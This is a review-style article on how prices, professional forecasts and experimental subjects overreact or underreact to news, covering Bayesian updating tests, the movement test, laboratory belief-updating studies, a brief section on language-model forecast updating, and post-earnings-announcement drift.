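# Overreaction and underreaction to news in markets and professional forecasts

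## What overreaction and underreaction mean and how they are tested

A price or forecast underreacts to news when it moves in the right direction but not far enough, so later moves tend to continue the same way. It overreacts when it moves too far, so later moves tend to reverse the first. With either error, someone who knows only how a share price or forecast last moved can predict its next move better than chance.

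Psychologists and financial economists came to the subject separately. Psychologists, beginning with Ward Edwards and his students in the 1960s, compared the probabilities people state with those given by probability theory. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, reviews what they and later economists found. Financial economists asked whether the prices of securities "fully reflect" available information, which is how Fama (1970) defined an efficient market. In both fields, a reaction is too large or too small only relative to the correct one, which Bayes' rule gives for probabilities.

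### An update of the right size

A forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, then receives a report from a source that is right four times in five, whether or not the event will happen. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in odds. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing this report if the event will happen divided by the probability of seeing it if the event will not. The old odds are 1 to 4. A favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, so the new odds are 1 to 1 and the forecast should rise to 50%. An unfavourable report has a ratio of 1/4, so the new odds are 1 to 16 and the forecast should fall to 1/17, or about 6%.

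Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use these numbers and model misreaction by raising the likelihood ratio to a power. A forecaster with a power of 2 treats a ratio of 4 as if it were 16, and so moves from 20% to 80% after a positive report or to 1.5% after a negative one. A forecaster with a power of 1/2 treats the ratio as 2, and moves to 33% or 11%. The direction of a move does not show who has erred, because all the forecasters move the same way on the same report. Size alone does not show it either. A jump from 20% to 50% is correct here but would be far too large if the source were right only 55% of the time.

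### Why rational forecasts form a martingale

Before the report arrives, the rational forecaster can calculate what her forecast will be, on average, after she reads it. The chance of a favourable report is 32%, which is 0.2 × 0.8 from the cases where the event is coming plus 0.8 × 0.2 from false alarms. Her new forecast will therefore be 50% with probability 0.32 and 1/17 with probability 0.68. The average is 0.16 + 0.04, or 20%, the same as her current forecast. The same holds for any kind of signal. If she expected her forecast to be 30% next week, the evidence behind that expectation would already justify 30% today.

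A martingale is a series whose expected next change is always zero, whatever its history. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) extends this property from single probabilities to forecasts that give a whole distribution, such as a probability for each part of a range of possible temperatures.

The martingale property requires that changes in a forecast average zero across all the ways events might have gone, including those in which the forecast would have fallen sharply. Rises and falls need not be equally common. In the example, the forecast falls about twice as often as it rises, but by a smaller amount. A forecast can also rise for a long time without violating the property. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win unless he commits a gaffe before election day. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly,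 so if none comes, the forecast of an observer who updates perfectly will rise in small steps for weeks and never fall.

Misreaction breaks the property. If both forecasters start from a correct 20%, the one who doubles the power of the report has an average next forecast of 26.6%, and the one who halves it averages 18.2%. Researchers test for this predictability with different tools, depending on whether they have prices, forecasts with known outcomes, or a running series of probabilities.

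### Drift and reversal in prices

A share price is not quite a martingale even in a perfectly efficient market, because shareholders expect a return for waiting and for bearing risk. Fama, in *My Life in Finance*, puts the requirement in terms of what is left over: once the analyst subtracts that compensation, the remainder should average zero given past information. Mishkin (1978) writes it as

Z = R − R*, with the expected value of Z equal to zero,

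where R is the actual return over a period and R* is the return that investors should have expected at its start. Z is the abnormal return.

To test for misreaction, an analyst collects many dated announcements, such as earnings reports, and sorts them into good and bad news. For each firm and day, she subtracts the normal return from the actual return to get the abnormal return. She then averages the abnormal returns across the firms in each group and adds up the daily averages, starting after the announcement is public. If prices reacted correctly, the running sum stays near zero. If it keeps rising after good news and falling after bad news, this drift indicates underreaction. If it moves opposite to the initial price reaction, this reversal indicates overreaction.

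The averaging is necessary because most of a single share's price movement after an announcement comes from later news, but it also limits what the method can detect. Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, points out that returns become more dispersed across firms around announcements. Some of that dispersion could be irrational overreaction to some firms' news and underreaction to others', which would cancel out in the average.

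### Regressing errors on revisions

Forecasts of inflation or growth come with something that share prices lack, a published outcome. That allows a more direct test. Messina, Sinclair and Stekler (2014), in *What Can We Learn From Revisions to the Greenbook Forecasts?*, apply it to the economic forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's staff. In words, the regression is

outcome − forecast = a + b × (forecast − previous forecast) + noise.

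The left side is the forecast error. The bracket on the right is the forecast revision, and both forecasts in it must be for the same event, such as growth in the third quarter of a given year. The constant a measures any steady tendency to forecast too low or too high. The slope b is the error-on-revision coefficient.

For a rational forecaster, b is zero. She knew her own revision when she issued the forecast, so if it helped to predict the error, she could have used it to improve the forecast. Suppose she raises her inflation forecast from 2% to 3%, and a is zero. If b is 0.5, inflation averages 3.5% after revisions like this one, so she revised too little. If b is −0.5, inflation averages 2.5%, so she revised twice as much as she should have. A positive b therefore means underreaction, and a negative b means overreaction. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic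 Expectations*, credit the current form of the test to a 2015 paper by Coibion and Gorodnichenko. Researchers have since found both positive and negative values of b in surveys of professional forecasters.

The idea dates back at least to Nordhaus's *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), which proposed that in an efficient series of forecasts, both the errors and the revisions should be uncorrelated with all past revisions. Checking one revision against the next doesn't require knowing the outcome, so an analyst can do it on questions that are still open. If upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions, the forecaster is adjusting to news slowly. Nordhaus ran 51 such tests on macroeconomic, energy and oil-price forecasts, and 50 showed positive correlation.

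The signs of b and of Nordhaus's correlation between revisions can both mislead. The current forecast is added in the revision and subtracted in the error, so a forecaster who adds a random half-point to her number raises the revision and lowers the error by the same amount, which pushes b below zero. Whether to call that overreaction is partly a matter of taste, since she did move on no information, but it is a different fault from reading too much into real news. Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing Fixed-Event Forecast Revisions*, raise a related problem for Nordhaus's correlation. Experts often adjust a numerical forecast by intuition, and the sign of the correlation depends on how that intuition evolves and how it relates to the news. They conclude that a non-zero correlation cannot be directly interpreted as either smoothing or overreaction. I would not discard the correlation,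 but it is weaker evidence than a slope estimated against outcomes.

### The movement test

Augenblick and Rabin's test uses a series of probability forecasts for a yes-or-no event, and requires neither a model of returns nor knowledge of what news arrived. It compares movement with the fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. Uncertainty at a forecast of p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.16 at 20%, and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

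The proof takes a few lines. Let the forecast go from p to q. Movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)],

and multiplying this out gives (2p − 1)(p − q). The factor 2p − 1 is already fixed when the new forecast arrives, and the martingale property makes the expected value of p − q zero. The product therefore averages zero for every step, and so does the sum over all steps.

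Once the event has happened or failed to happen, no uncertainty remains. A forecast that starts at 20% should therefore have a total squared movement of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on average by resolution, whatever the news is and however many updates it causes. A forecast that goes from 20% to 60% to 0% has a total squared movement of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, more than three times that average.

That path is still no evidence of an error. Suppose one piece of news is due, and that it will take a rational forecaster from 20% to 60% a third of the time and to 0% otherwise. From 60%, the event then happens three times in five. Three paths are possible:

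| Path | Probability | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 0% | 2/3 | 0.04 |
| 20%, 60%, 100% | 1/5 | 0.32 |
| 20%, 60%, 0% | 2/15 | 0.52 |

The probability-weighted average of the movements is exactly 0.16. The path that looked erratic occurs about 13% of the time even when no one makes an error.

A single path of forecasts is evidence against a forecaster only if its movement is extremely high. Movement is never negative, so it can only rarely be many times its average. Augenblick and Rabin derive a tighter bound, which puts the 5% cutoff at about 2.2 for a forecast that starts at 20%. Each swing of forty percentage points adds 0.16, so a forecaster would have to make about fourteen such swings on one question to cross it. There is no useful cutoff for low movement, because a proper forecast can move very little. When the politician wins without a gaffe, for example, the forecast for him may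 have climbed from 50% to 100% in a hundred steps of half a point. Its total movement would then be 0.0025, one hundredth of the expected 0.25.

So the test needs many questions. The analyst averages movement and uncertainty reduction across them and tests whether the gap between the two averages is larger than chance would produce. Augenblick and Rabin suggest, from simulations, that the usual statistical approximation is safe once total movement reaches about 3, which takes roughly nineteen questions if each starts at 20%. Detecting a mild bias may take far more.

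Running the earlier forecasters through both tests shows how the results line up. Each starts at 20%, sees one report, and then learns the outcome:

| Forecaster | After a favourable report | After an unfavourable report | Error-on-revision coefficient | Average total movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 50% | 6% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Overreacting | 80% | 1.5% | −0.44 | 0.29 |
| Underreacting | 33% | 11% | +0.99 | 0.14 |

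The regression shows the underreaction clearly, but the movement test barely detects it, which is a real weakness of the test. A forecaster who ignores every report and stays at 20% until the outcome arrives shows average movement of exactly 0.16, and so passes. Augenblick and Rabin defend this by arguing that a person may reasonably have missed a signal, which seems fair for an obscure signal but less so for front-page news.

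Excess movement also has more than one possible cause. The expression (2p − 1)(p − q) is positive when the forecast moves toward 50%, so the test measures a tendency to drift back toward the point of greatest uncertainty. Overreaction produces this tendency, but so does base-rate neglect, in which people give too little weight to what they believed before the latest news. The effect of base-rate neglect can be much larger. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, overweighting signals by a quarter raised movement to 1.27 times the rational level, while underweighting prior beliefs by a quarter raised it to 2.44 times. Random noise in the reported numbers also adds movement, but the effect is small unless there is a lot of noise. Because 2p − 1 is zero at p = 50%, a step that starts at exactly 50% contributes nothing to the test.

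The test carries over easily between settings. Someone who checks a forecast weekly instead of daily will see less movement on many paths, but the equality still holds on average. The result of a test for correlation between successive changes, by contrast, depends on the interval chosen. The equality test also detects a problem that calibration checks miss. A forecaster is calibrated if events she calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. A forecaster who forgets everything except the latest report can be calibrated and still keep changing her mind indefinitely without learning anything.

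The method does not work for quantities without fixed bounds, such as the expected value of a company. It relies on probabilities lying between 0 and 1, which makes a long series of large swings improbable. A company's expected value may move back and forth between two figures a hundred times for good reasons if there was always a small chance of a far larger change, so an analyst would need to know how uncertain investors were before calling the movement excessive.

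### The joint-hypothesis problem

Tests that use stock returns face a further difficulty, known as the joint-hypothesis problem. The abnormal return is the actual return minus a normal one, which nobody observes, so the analyst has to estimate it from a model of how much return investors require for each kind of risk. If shares keep rising after good news, the market may have underreacted, or the shares may have become riskier in a way the model omits, so that the extra return compensates investors for risk. Fama (1991) concludes that market efficiency "per se is not testable". Every test of it also tests the model, so a failed test may mean that the market is inefficient or that the model is wrong.

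Errors in estimating normal returns matter more over longer periods. Fama gives the example of takeover targets, whose shares rise by more than 15% on average in the three days around the announcement. The normal return on a share is about 0.04% a day. If an analyst's estimate were double that, the error over three days would be only 0.12 percentage points, which is negligible next to the 15% rise. Over sixty trading days, the same mistake would add up to 2.4 points, enough to be mistaken for drift. The problem therefore has little effect on short-window studies of the first reaction, but it can distort studies of slow continuation or reversal, which bear most directly on misreaction.

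Early studies of takeovers, for example, found that the acquiring companies' shares hardly moved on the announcement and then fell for months. Fama lists three possible explanations without choosing between them. The acquirers may have overpaid and the market may have been slow to recognize it. The measure of normal returns may have been biased. Or the pattern may have been limited to those years, since a later study of about 400 acquirers between 1982 and 1986 found no such fall.

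Some kinds of evidence avoid the problem, wholly or in large part, because the right answer or the payoff is known. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher sets the reliability of each signal, so she can compute the correct probability after every draw and compare it with the subject's answer without using an asset-pricing model. Survey forecasts can be compared with published outcomes and include no payment for risk, but the researcher still has to assume that forecasters report what they really expect. A forecaster who suffers more for missing a recession than for a false alarm may deliberately report a gloomier forecast than she believes.

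Betting and prediction markets fall between surveys and the stock market. Their prices come from trading, but a contract that pays a fixed sum only if a team wins has a definite value by the end of the match. Compensation for risk and waiting is likely to be small, because the bet lasts a few hours and the result has little to do with the rest of the bettor's wealth. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) find that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones in an experiment, in betting markets and in financial markets.

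## Laboratory experiments on how people update beliefs

In the standard experiment on belief updating, a researcher has two bags of poker chips, one mostly red and one mostly blue. She picks a bag in secret, draws some chips from it and asks the subject how likely it is that they came from the mostly red bag. Ward Edwards found that people in such tasks usually adjust their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, a tendency known as conservatism. Benjamin later surveyed about 500 sets of experimental conditions from 21 papers and also concluded that people infer too little from what they see far more often than too much, even when they see only a few draws.

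### Conservatism and base-rate neglect

In 1973 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that people neglect the base rate, which is how common something was before the evidence arrived. This looks like the opposite error. The forecaster in the earlier example starts at 20% and receives a report that is right four times in five. She should move to 50% if the report is favourable and 6% if it is unfavourable. If she ignores her starting point entirely, she will go to 80% after a favourable report and stay at 20% after an unfavourable one, overreacting to good news and underreacting to bad news.

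Benjamin's central conclusion is that people make both errors at once: they give too little weight to the evidence and too little to the base rate. Economists usually measure the two together with an equation in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

new log-odds = α × (old log-odds) ± γ × (strength of the signal).

The strength of a signal is the size of the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule sets both α, the weight on the base rate, and γ, the weight on the signal, to 1. A value of α below 1 is base-rate neglect, and a value of γ below 1 is underinference, meaning that the person treats the signal as weaker than it is. If both are one half, the forecaster who started at 20% moves to 50% after the favourable report, which is the correct answer, because her two errors cancel. After the unfavourable report the errors add up, and she stays at 20% when she should have fallen to 6%.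 Experimenters therefore can't infer much about how someone reasons from one correct answer, and have to vary the base rate and the signal separately.

Base-rate neglect can also produce severe underreaction. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, describe a genetic trait found in 1% of newborns and two tests whose errors are unrelated. Of the babies who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait, compared with 20% of those who test positive on test B. A positive result on test B raises the odds of having the trait from 1:99 to 1:4, a factor of about 25, and a positive result on test A raises them by a factor of 231. A baby who tests positive on both therefore has odds of about 58:1, or a probability of 98.3%. Most people find this hard to believe because 20% sounds like a reason for doubt. When Piccione and Rubinstein put versions of the question to students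 in New York and East Anglia, most used a simple rule, such as averaging the two percentages or taking the larger one. For these numbers, the common rules give answers between 14% and 76%. The students weren't paid for accuracy, so the survey shows which shortcuts people use but is a poor guide to how often they would use them when accuracy mattered.

### Strength and weight of evidence

Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but nobody knows which side. One person sees three heads in three tosses, and another sees ten heads in 17. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 60/40, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The seven tails in the longer sample therefore cancel seven of the heads, leaving three. Both people should put the odds at 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. But people are more confident that the coin favours heads after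 seeing three heads in three tosses than after seeing ten in 17.

Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, explained this by distinguishing the strength of evidence, which is how extreme it looks, from its weight, which is how reliable it is. (Strength has a broader meaning in the log-odds equation, where it covers everything that Bayes' rule would take from the evidence.) For the coin, the proportion of heads is the strength and the number of tosses is the weight. In a letter of recommendation, the warmth of the praise is the strength and the credibility of the writer is the weight. People attend too much to strength and too little to weight, so they are overconfident when a small sample looks striking and underconfident when a large one looks unremarkable.

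The error can even reverse the ranking of two pieces of evidence. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) give the example of a coin with a 70% bias toward either heads or tails. Four heads in five tosses is a surplus of three heads over tails, and 32 heads in 60 tosses is a surplus of four. The larger sample is therefore slightly stronger evidence that the coin favors heads, with a probability of 97% against 93%, but people find the smaller sample more convincing.

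Griffin and Tversky used the distinction between the strength and weight of evidence to reconcile conservatism with jumping to conclusions. Most studies that found conservatism had used large samples, while most that found people jumping to conclusions had used small ones. This can only be part of the answer, because Benjamin's survey found underinference in small samples too. Neglect of sample size explains why people underinfer more as samples grow, but not why they sometimes overreact. The distinction also matters outside questionnaires. In *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*, Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001) ran laboratory markets in which strength and weight affected trading, prices and traders' wealth as well as their confidence.

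### System neglect

In coin-flip experiments, the coin's bias stays the same, but investors and forecasters often have to judge whether the world has changed. Massey and Wu designed an experiment to study this problem. A computer starts by drawing balls from an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, there is a fixed chance that it switches permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls. After each draw, subjects state the probability that the switch has happened. They know the mix of balls in each urn and the chance of a switch, so they have enough information to calculate the correct probability.

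Suppose the first two balls are blue. In a noisy and stable system, the urns contain 60% and 40% red balls and the chance of a switch is 5% per draw. There are three possible histories:

| History | Prior probability | How much better than "no switch" it explains two blue balls | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch before the first ball | 0.05 | 2.25 times | 0.113 |
| Switch before the second ball | 0.0475 | 1.5 times | 0.071 |
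| No switch | 0.9025 | 1 | 0.903 |

The switch histories account for 0.184 of a total of 1.086, so the correct answer for the stable system is 17%. In a precise and unstable system, with urns that are 90% and 10% red and a 20% chance of a switch, the correct answer after the same two balls is 97%. Someone who says 60% in both systems overreacts badly in the stable one and underreacts badly in the unstable one. The example comes from Li, Massey and Wu (2025). *Learning to detect change* gives 92% for the unstable system, but that is the answer for a 10% chance of a switch.

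Subjects adjust to the system that generates the signals, but not enough. Massey and Wu call this system neglect and attribute it to salience, because subjects have the balls in front of them, while the make-up of the urns and the chance of a switch are less noticeable. In two experiments on probabilities and one on predicting the next ball, they found overreaction most often when signals were noisy and the system was stable, and underreaction most often when signals were precise and the system was unstable.

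The hypothesis is only about relative reactions. It would still hold if people overreacted everywhere, as long as they overreacted most in noisy and stable systems. It is therefore more useful for comparing two settings than for predicting whether people in one of them will overreact.

In Massey and Wu's experiment, the system changed after every trial, so subjects had little chance to learn any one system. Li and colleagues gave subjects more practice by keeping each of 240 students in a single system for 20 trials of ten draws. They told the students after every trial when the switch had occurred and paid them for accuracy. System neglect shrank only modestly, and average performance did not improve overall. Students did learn in some of the systems with precise signals, partly because the feedback there was consistent, in that the strategy that would have earned the most on one trial also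 did well on others.

### Weak signals and strong signals

Earlier experiments that showed subjects a single draw used only draws that indicated the correct bag at least 60% of the time. Augenblick and colleagues suspected that people would overreact to weaker signals, and built a model to explain why.

In the model, a person knows which way a signal points but has only a rough estimate of its strength. Because she knows the estimate is rough, she shades it toward the strength that signals usually have. A weak signal then seems stronger to her than it is, and a strong one seems weaker. If both the true strengths and her errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the strength she perceives is, on average,

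perceived strength = k × S^β,

where S is the true strength. The exponent β is the share of the variation in her estimates that comes from real differences between signals and not from her own errors. It lies between 0 and 1, and the lower it is, the less her beliefs respond to how strong the signal really is. Overinference turns into underinference at the point where perceived and true strength are equal.

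The researchers tested this with 500 people recruited online. Each participant saw one card from one of two decks, which had opposite proportions of spades and diamonds, and stated the probability that it came from a given deck. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, so nobody could work out the proportions at a glance. The card pointed to the right deck between just over 50% and about 95% of the time. The fitted values were k = 0.88 and β = 0.76, which imply that people switch from overreaction to underreaction at a signal that is right 64% of the time. Participants treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong.

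The fitted curve implies that people report a probability of 52% after a signal that is right 51% of the time, an overreaction of one percentage point, and 83% after a signal that is right 90% of the time, an underreaction of seven points. Responding twice as strongly as warranted to a weak signal matters mainly when weak signals keep arriving, as they do in a market that trades every day.

A second experiment, also with 500 people, added decks to vary the starting probability among a half, a third and a quarter. The switching point was similar, and correcting for base-rate neglect hardly changed the result. In both experiments, the pattern was stronger in earlier rounds and among people whose answers were more erratic, as expected if it comes from imprecise estimates of strength. The researchers also confirmed Griffin and Tversky's finding that people react less to several signals than to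 one signal of the same total strength. This shortfall was about equal at every strength, so it appears to be a separate error.

The researchers then moved from card puzzles to basketball, asking 500 fans to update a team's chance of winning after a made or missed shot. They took the correct answers from a calculator based on past games. A basket in the first quarter changes a team's chance of winning only slightly, while one late in the fourth can decide the game. Fans knew that late baskets matter more but misjudged how much more.

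For real markets, the researchers used the movement test, which compares the squared changes in a probability with the fall in uncertainty. They used time to resolution as a stand-in for signal strength, since a day's news is more informative about a share index's level tomorrow than about its level in three months. The betting data cover about 260,000 sporting events on the Betfair exchange between 2006 and 2014. The financial data are prices of options on the S&P 500 share index from 1996 to 2018, which can be used to calculate the market-implied probability of each range of returns.

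| Setting | Weak or early signals | Strong or late signals | Where overreaction turns to underreaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, even starting odds | More than 2 times the correct weight | About 2/3 of the correct weight | Signal right 64% of the time |
| Cards, varied starting odds | Too much weight | Too little weight | Signal right 68% of the time |
| Basketball fans | About 1.6 times the correct weight | Less than 2/3 of the correct weight | Third quarter |
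| Sports betting | Too much movement | Too little movement | Before the end of the game; in basketball, around the end of the third quarter |
| S&P 500 options | Too much movement | Too little movement, or the right amount | About 10 trading days before expiry |

The switch from overreaction to underreaction does not always come at 64%. With the values fitted to the basketball fans (k = 0.40, β = 0.41), it comes at a signal that is right only about 55% of the time. The difference makes sense if people shade toward whatever signal strength they think is typical. But the model doesn't predict what they will take as typical, so a threshold from one setting can't be applied in another.

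The market results are statistically clear but vary in size. The researchers divided each event into 24 periods and regressed average movement on average uncertainty reduction across them. Bayesian prices would give a slope of 1 and a constant of zero. The slopes in sports ran from 0.81 for basketball to 0.95 for ice hockey, and the slope for options was 0.68, or 0.73 after an adjustment for risk. In sports, the constant was about the amount of movement that would be added if a probability rose three percentage points and fell back in each period for no reason. Option prices moved too much in total over the full life of an option, even though they moved too little, or about the right amount, near the end.

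Unlike the card experiments, these market tests do not isolate the cause, and Augenblick and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out alternatives such as base-rate neglect. The best reason to accept their explanation is that a simulation using values fitted to the card experiment produces the same crossing pattern. The market data alone would support the explanation much less firmly.

### When the weak/strong pattern fails

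The model assumes that people notice a signal and know which way it points. If they ignore faint signals, they will underreact to them. If they can't tell whether the news is good or bad, they will tend to stay close to their prior beliefs, which also produces underreaction.

When people forecast a number rather than a yes-or-no event, the persistence of the series also matters. At a persistence of 0.5, half of any departure from the average remains one period later; at 1, the series is a random walk and the whole departure remains. Hassan Afrouzi and four co-authors (2023) found that people in a forecasting experiment overreacted to news, but much less when the series was more persistent. Augenblick and colleagues note that in many related studies the error turns into underreaction as the series approaches a random walk. They suggest that a long-lasting shock acts like a strong signal, a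 plausible link that they leave for future work. Someone who always expects 80% of a shock to last would show this pattern, overshooting in the 0.5 series and undershooting in the random walk.

The two-bag experiment is also about as simple as an updating experiment can be. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2023) propose that when there are many possible states of the world, people first narrow their attention to the few that best fit the news, then update imprecisely among those. After a good earnings report, for instance, an investor might think mainly about the possibility that the company is outstanding and forget the many ordinary companies that also have good quarters. Diagnostic expectations, in which people overweight outcomes that recent news has made more likely, rest on a similar idea. The model predicts overreaction when the environment is complex,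 the signals are noisy or starting beliefs are concentrated on middling states, and underreaction when the environment is simple, the signals are precise or starting beliefs are concentrated on extreme states. Ba and colleagues report that preregistered experiments support these predictions, and that neither limited attention nor imprecise processing alone can explain the data. If they are right, the conservatism in the early experiments was partly due to the simplicity of the two-bag setup.

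Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, identify a condition under which the weak/strong pattern fails. The strength of a signal usually depends on several features, and people adjust only partly for each. Neglecting one feature leads them to overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, unless it also makes them too sensitive to another feature, in which case they overreact to both. For example, someone who treats every opinion poll as if it had 1,000 respondents will overreact to a poll of 50 people whether it shows a narrow lead or a wide one. Bastianello and Imas support the model with a series of experiments. Knowing that news is strong is therefore not enough to predict underreaction, because one also has to know which of its features people overlook.

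Averages also hide large differences between people, so a group's average reaction may be correct even when hardly anyone in it reacts correctly. In *Belief Bias Identification*, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024) estimated many biases together in one experiment and found every one he tested for, in combinations that differed from person to person.

### Experts with money or a reputation at stake

The stakes in these experiments were low. In the first card experiment, only five of the 500 participants received a bonus, and it was at most $100. Li and colleagues paid at most eight cents per judgment. Subjects also used a base rate they had just been told, whereas a specialist has usually developed her own over years. Augenblick and colleagues caution that people may treat the two differently.

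Unlike the subjects in these experiments, an analyst also has to choose which news to follow and judge for herself how reliable it is. She may hold back a revision to avoid looking erratic to clients or readers, or exaggerate one to get their attention. Either way, her published forecast will move by the wrong amount even if she has understood the news perfectly. The card and urn experiments gave subjects no such audience, so they show which mistakes people make when trying to be accurate, but not how often analysts distort their forecasts in these ways.

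The betting and options data involve real money but do not show what each individual believes. A price reflects whoever is trading at that moment, and speculation can make it react more to news than the traders' own beliefs do. Price errors that resemble laboratory errors are therefore suggestive evidence, but not proof, that professional traders reason like the participants in the card-deck experiments.

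### Do language models update correctly?

Language models can also produce forecasts, and researchers can control what news a model receives. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), Yuan, Ding and Vlachos took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probabilities into a community prediction. They asked each model for a forecast as of the date the question opened, then asked again with a later date and the headline of a relevant news story. Across 1,613 question-story pairs, they compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the community prediction.

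By this standard, the models changed their forecasts too little. The three models trained to reason before answering matched the community's direction (up, down or unchanged) between 25% and 35% of the time, while random guessing would match it a third of the time. When the researchers asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model's agreement rose to 49%, so part of the difficulty was turning a judgment into a number. The two larger models did worse when the researchers also gave them all the earlier news.

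The test probably overstates the underreaction. The change in the community prediction reflects everything that happened between the question's opening and the story's date, while the model was given only one headline, which should have moved it less. The models also answered on a ten-point scale, but the scoring counted even small changes in the community prediction as moves. If the community went from 60% to 62%, a model that sensibly stayed at 6 out of 10 got no credit. Finally, the contents of an urn provide a known correct answer, but the community prediction does not, so if the crowd misreacts to news, a model that updated perfectly would score badly.

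The models were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so their scores are a poor guide to how the much larger models now in use would perform. A cleaner test would give a current model the urn tasks, where the correct probability is known, and vary the signals' reliability as Massey and Wu did.

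## Stock prices in the weeks after earnings and other company news

Earnings reports are a good way to test how share prices react to news, because listed US companies publish them every quarter and anyone can compare the reported figure with expectations. For decades, researchers found that shares kept rising for weeks after good earnings and kept falling after bad ones. This pattern, called post-earnings-announcement drift, is the best-known evidence that markets underreact to news, but it has largely disappeared except among the smallest US stocks.

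### How an earnings event study works

A profit of 60 cents a share is good news only if investors expected less. Researchers therefore measure the earnings surprise, which is reported earnings minus expected earnings. Martineau (2022), in *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift*, compares two measures of expected earnings, the median of the forecasts stock analysts issued in the previous 90 days and the company's earnings in the same quarter a year earlier. Dividing the surprise by the share price makes surprises comparable across companies. If a company with a $40 share price earned 50 cents a share in the same quarter last year, and analysts forecast 58 cents, a report of 60 cents is a surprise of 0.05% of the share price by the first measure and 0.25% by the second.

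Next, the researcher ranks the surprises and divides them into ten groups of about equal size, called deciles. Ranking keeps a few very large surprises from dominating the result. Martineau uses the previous quarter's boundaries between groups, because an investor on announcement day can't yet know what the rest of the current quarter's surprises will be.

For each company, the analyst then compounds the daily returns over a window and subtracts the compounded return on a portfolio of similar companies. If a share gains 2% on each of two days while the portfolio gains 1% on each, the cumulative abnormal return is 4.04% − 2.01%, or 2.03%. A window covering the announcement and the following day measures the first reaction. A window from the second day to the sixtieth measures the drift, and ends at about the time of the next report. Analysts usually summarize the results by subtracting the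 average for the bottom decile from the average for the top one. An investor would earn this difference, before costs, by buying the top group and selling the bottom group short, a bet that its shares will fall.

### How researchers found the drift

*An Empirical Evaluation of Accounting Income Numbers* (Ball and Brown, 1968) tested whether share prices responded to reported income, not whether they overreacted or underreacted to it. Some accounting theorists thought reported income was meaningless because it added unlike things together. Ball and Brown estimated how each company's annual income had moved with the income of other companies, and used this relation to predict the company's income. They classed a report as good news if income beat the prediction and as bad news if it fell short.

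Stock prices moved with income, but mostly in advance of the annual report. *Ball and Brown (1968)*, a textbook chapter on the study, quotes Ball and Brown's estimate that more timely sources had already supplied 85 to 90% of the report's content. They were troubled that prices kept moving in the direction of the surprise for up to two months afterwards. They suspected that trading costs had delayed some trades, and that their measure of market-wide income relied on figures investors did not yet have.

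Bernard and Thomas (1989), in *Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift*, found that buying stocks in the top decile of earnings surprises and selling those in the bottom decile earned about 4.2% over the 60 trading days after the announcement. In *Evidence that stock prices do not fully reflect the implications* (1990), they showed that part of this return arrived in the few days around the company's later earnings reports, when investors seemed surprised by news they could have predicted.

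Bernard and Thomas proposed that investors expect each quarter's earnings to match those of the same quarter a year earlier, as if earnings followed a seasonal random walk. But a company that beats last year's first quarter will probably beat last year's second quarter too, and perhaps its third. A year after the surprise, earnings are compared with the unusually good quarter itself, so they tend to fall short. Investors who missed this pattern would be pleased at first and disappointed by the fourth report. Returns followed the same pattern. Around the next three reports, companies in the top decile beat those in the bottom one by 1.32%, 0.70% and 0.04%, and around the fourth they trailed by 0.66%.

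Investors probably don't ignore the link between one quarter's earnings and the next, but they may misjudge its size. Ball and Bartov (1996), in *How naive is the stock market's use of earnings information?*, rejected the hypothesis that investors ignore the link altogether.

### A market experiment on the cause

Stock data can't easily show whether this mistake causes the drift, because researchers can't observe what investors expect or remove the correlation in earnings between quarters. In *Earnings Autocorrelation and the Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift*, Fink, Palan and Theissen (2023) ran a laboratory market with and without this correlation. In one version, a company's earnings were equally likely to rise or fall by a fixed amount, whatever had happened before. In the other, good surprises tended to follow good ones. Traders knew the exact rule in both versions.

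Prices drifted after announcements in both versions, but more strongly in the second. Misjudging what one quarter's earnings imply for the next can therefore strengthen the drift, but isn't needed for it. The researchers had set the rules, so they knew what the shares were worth. Prices moved too little at first, and the drift then closed only part of the gap between price and value. Traders in the simpler version had no pattern in earnings to misread, so their slow reaction looks more like the conservatism in the poker-chip experiments than a specific error about accounting.

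Inattention may also have contributed. The first adjustment was more complete in the version with correlated earnings, and Fink and colleagues think this may be because the harder task made traders concentrate. Other researchers have tested for inattention using real companies that report on Fridays or busy days.

### Risk and trading costs as rival explanations

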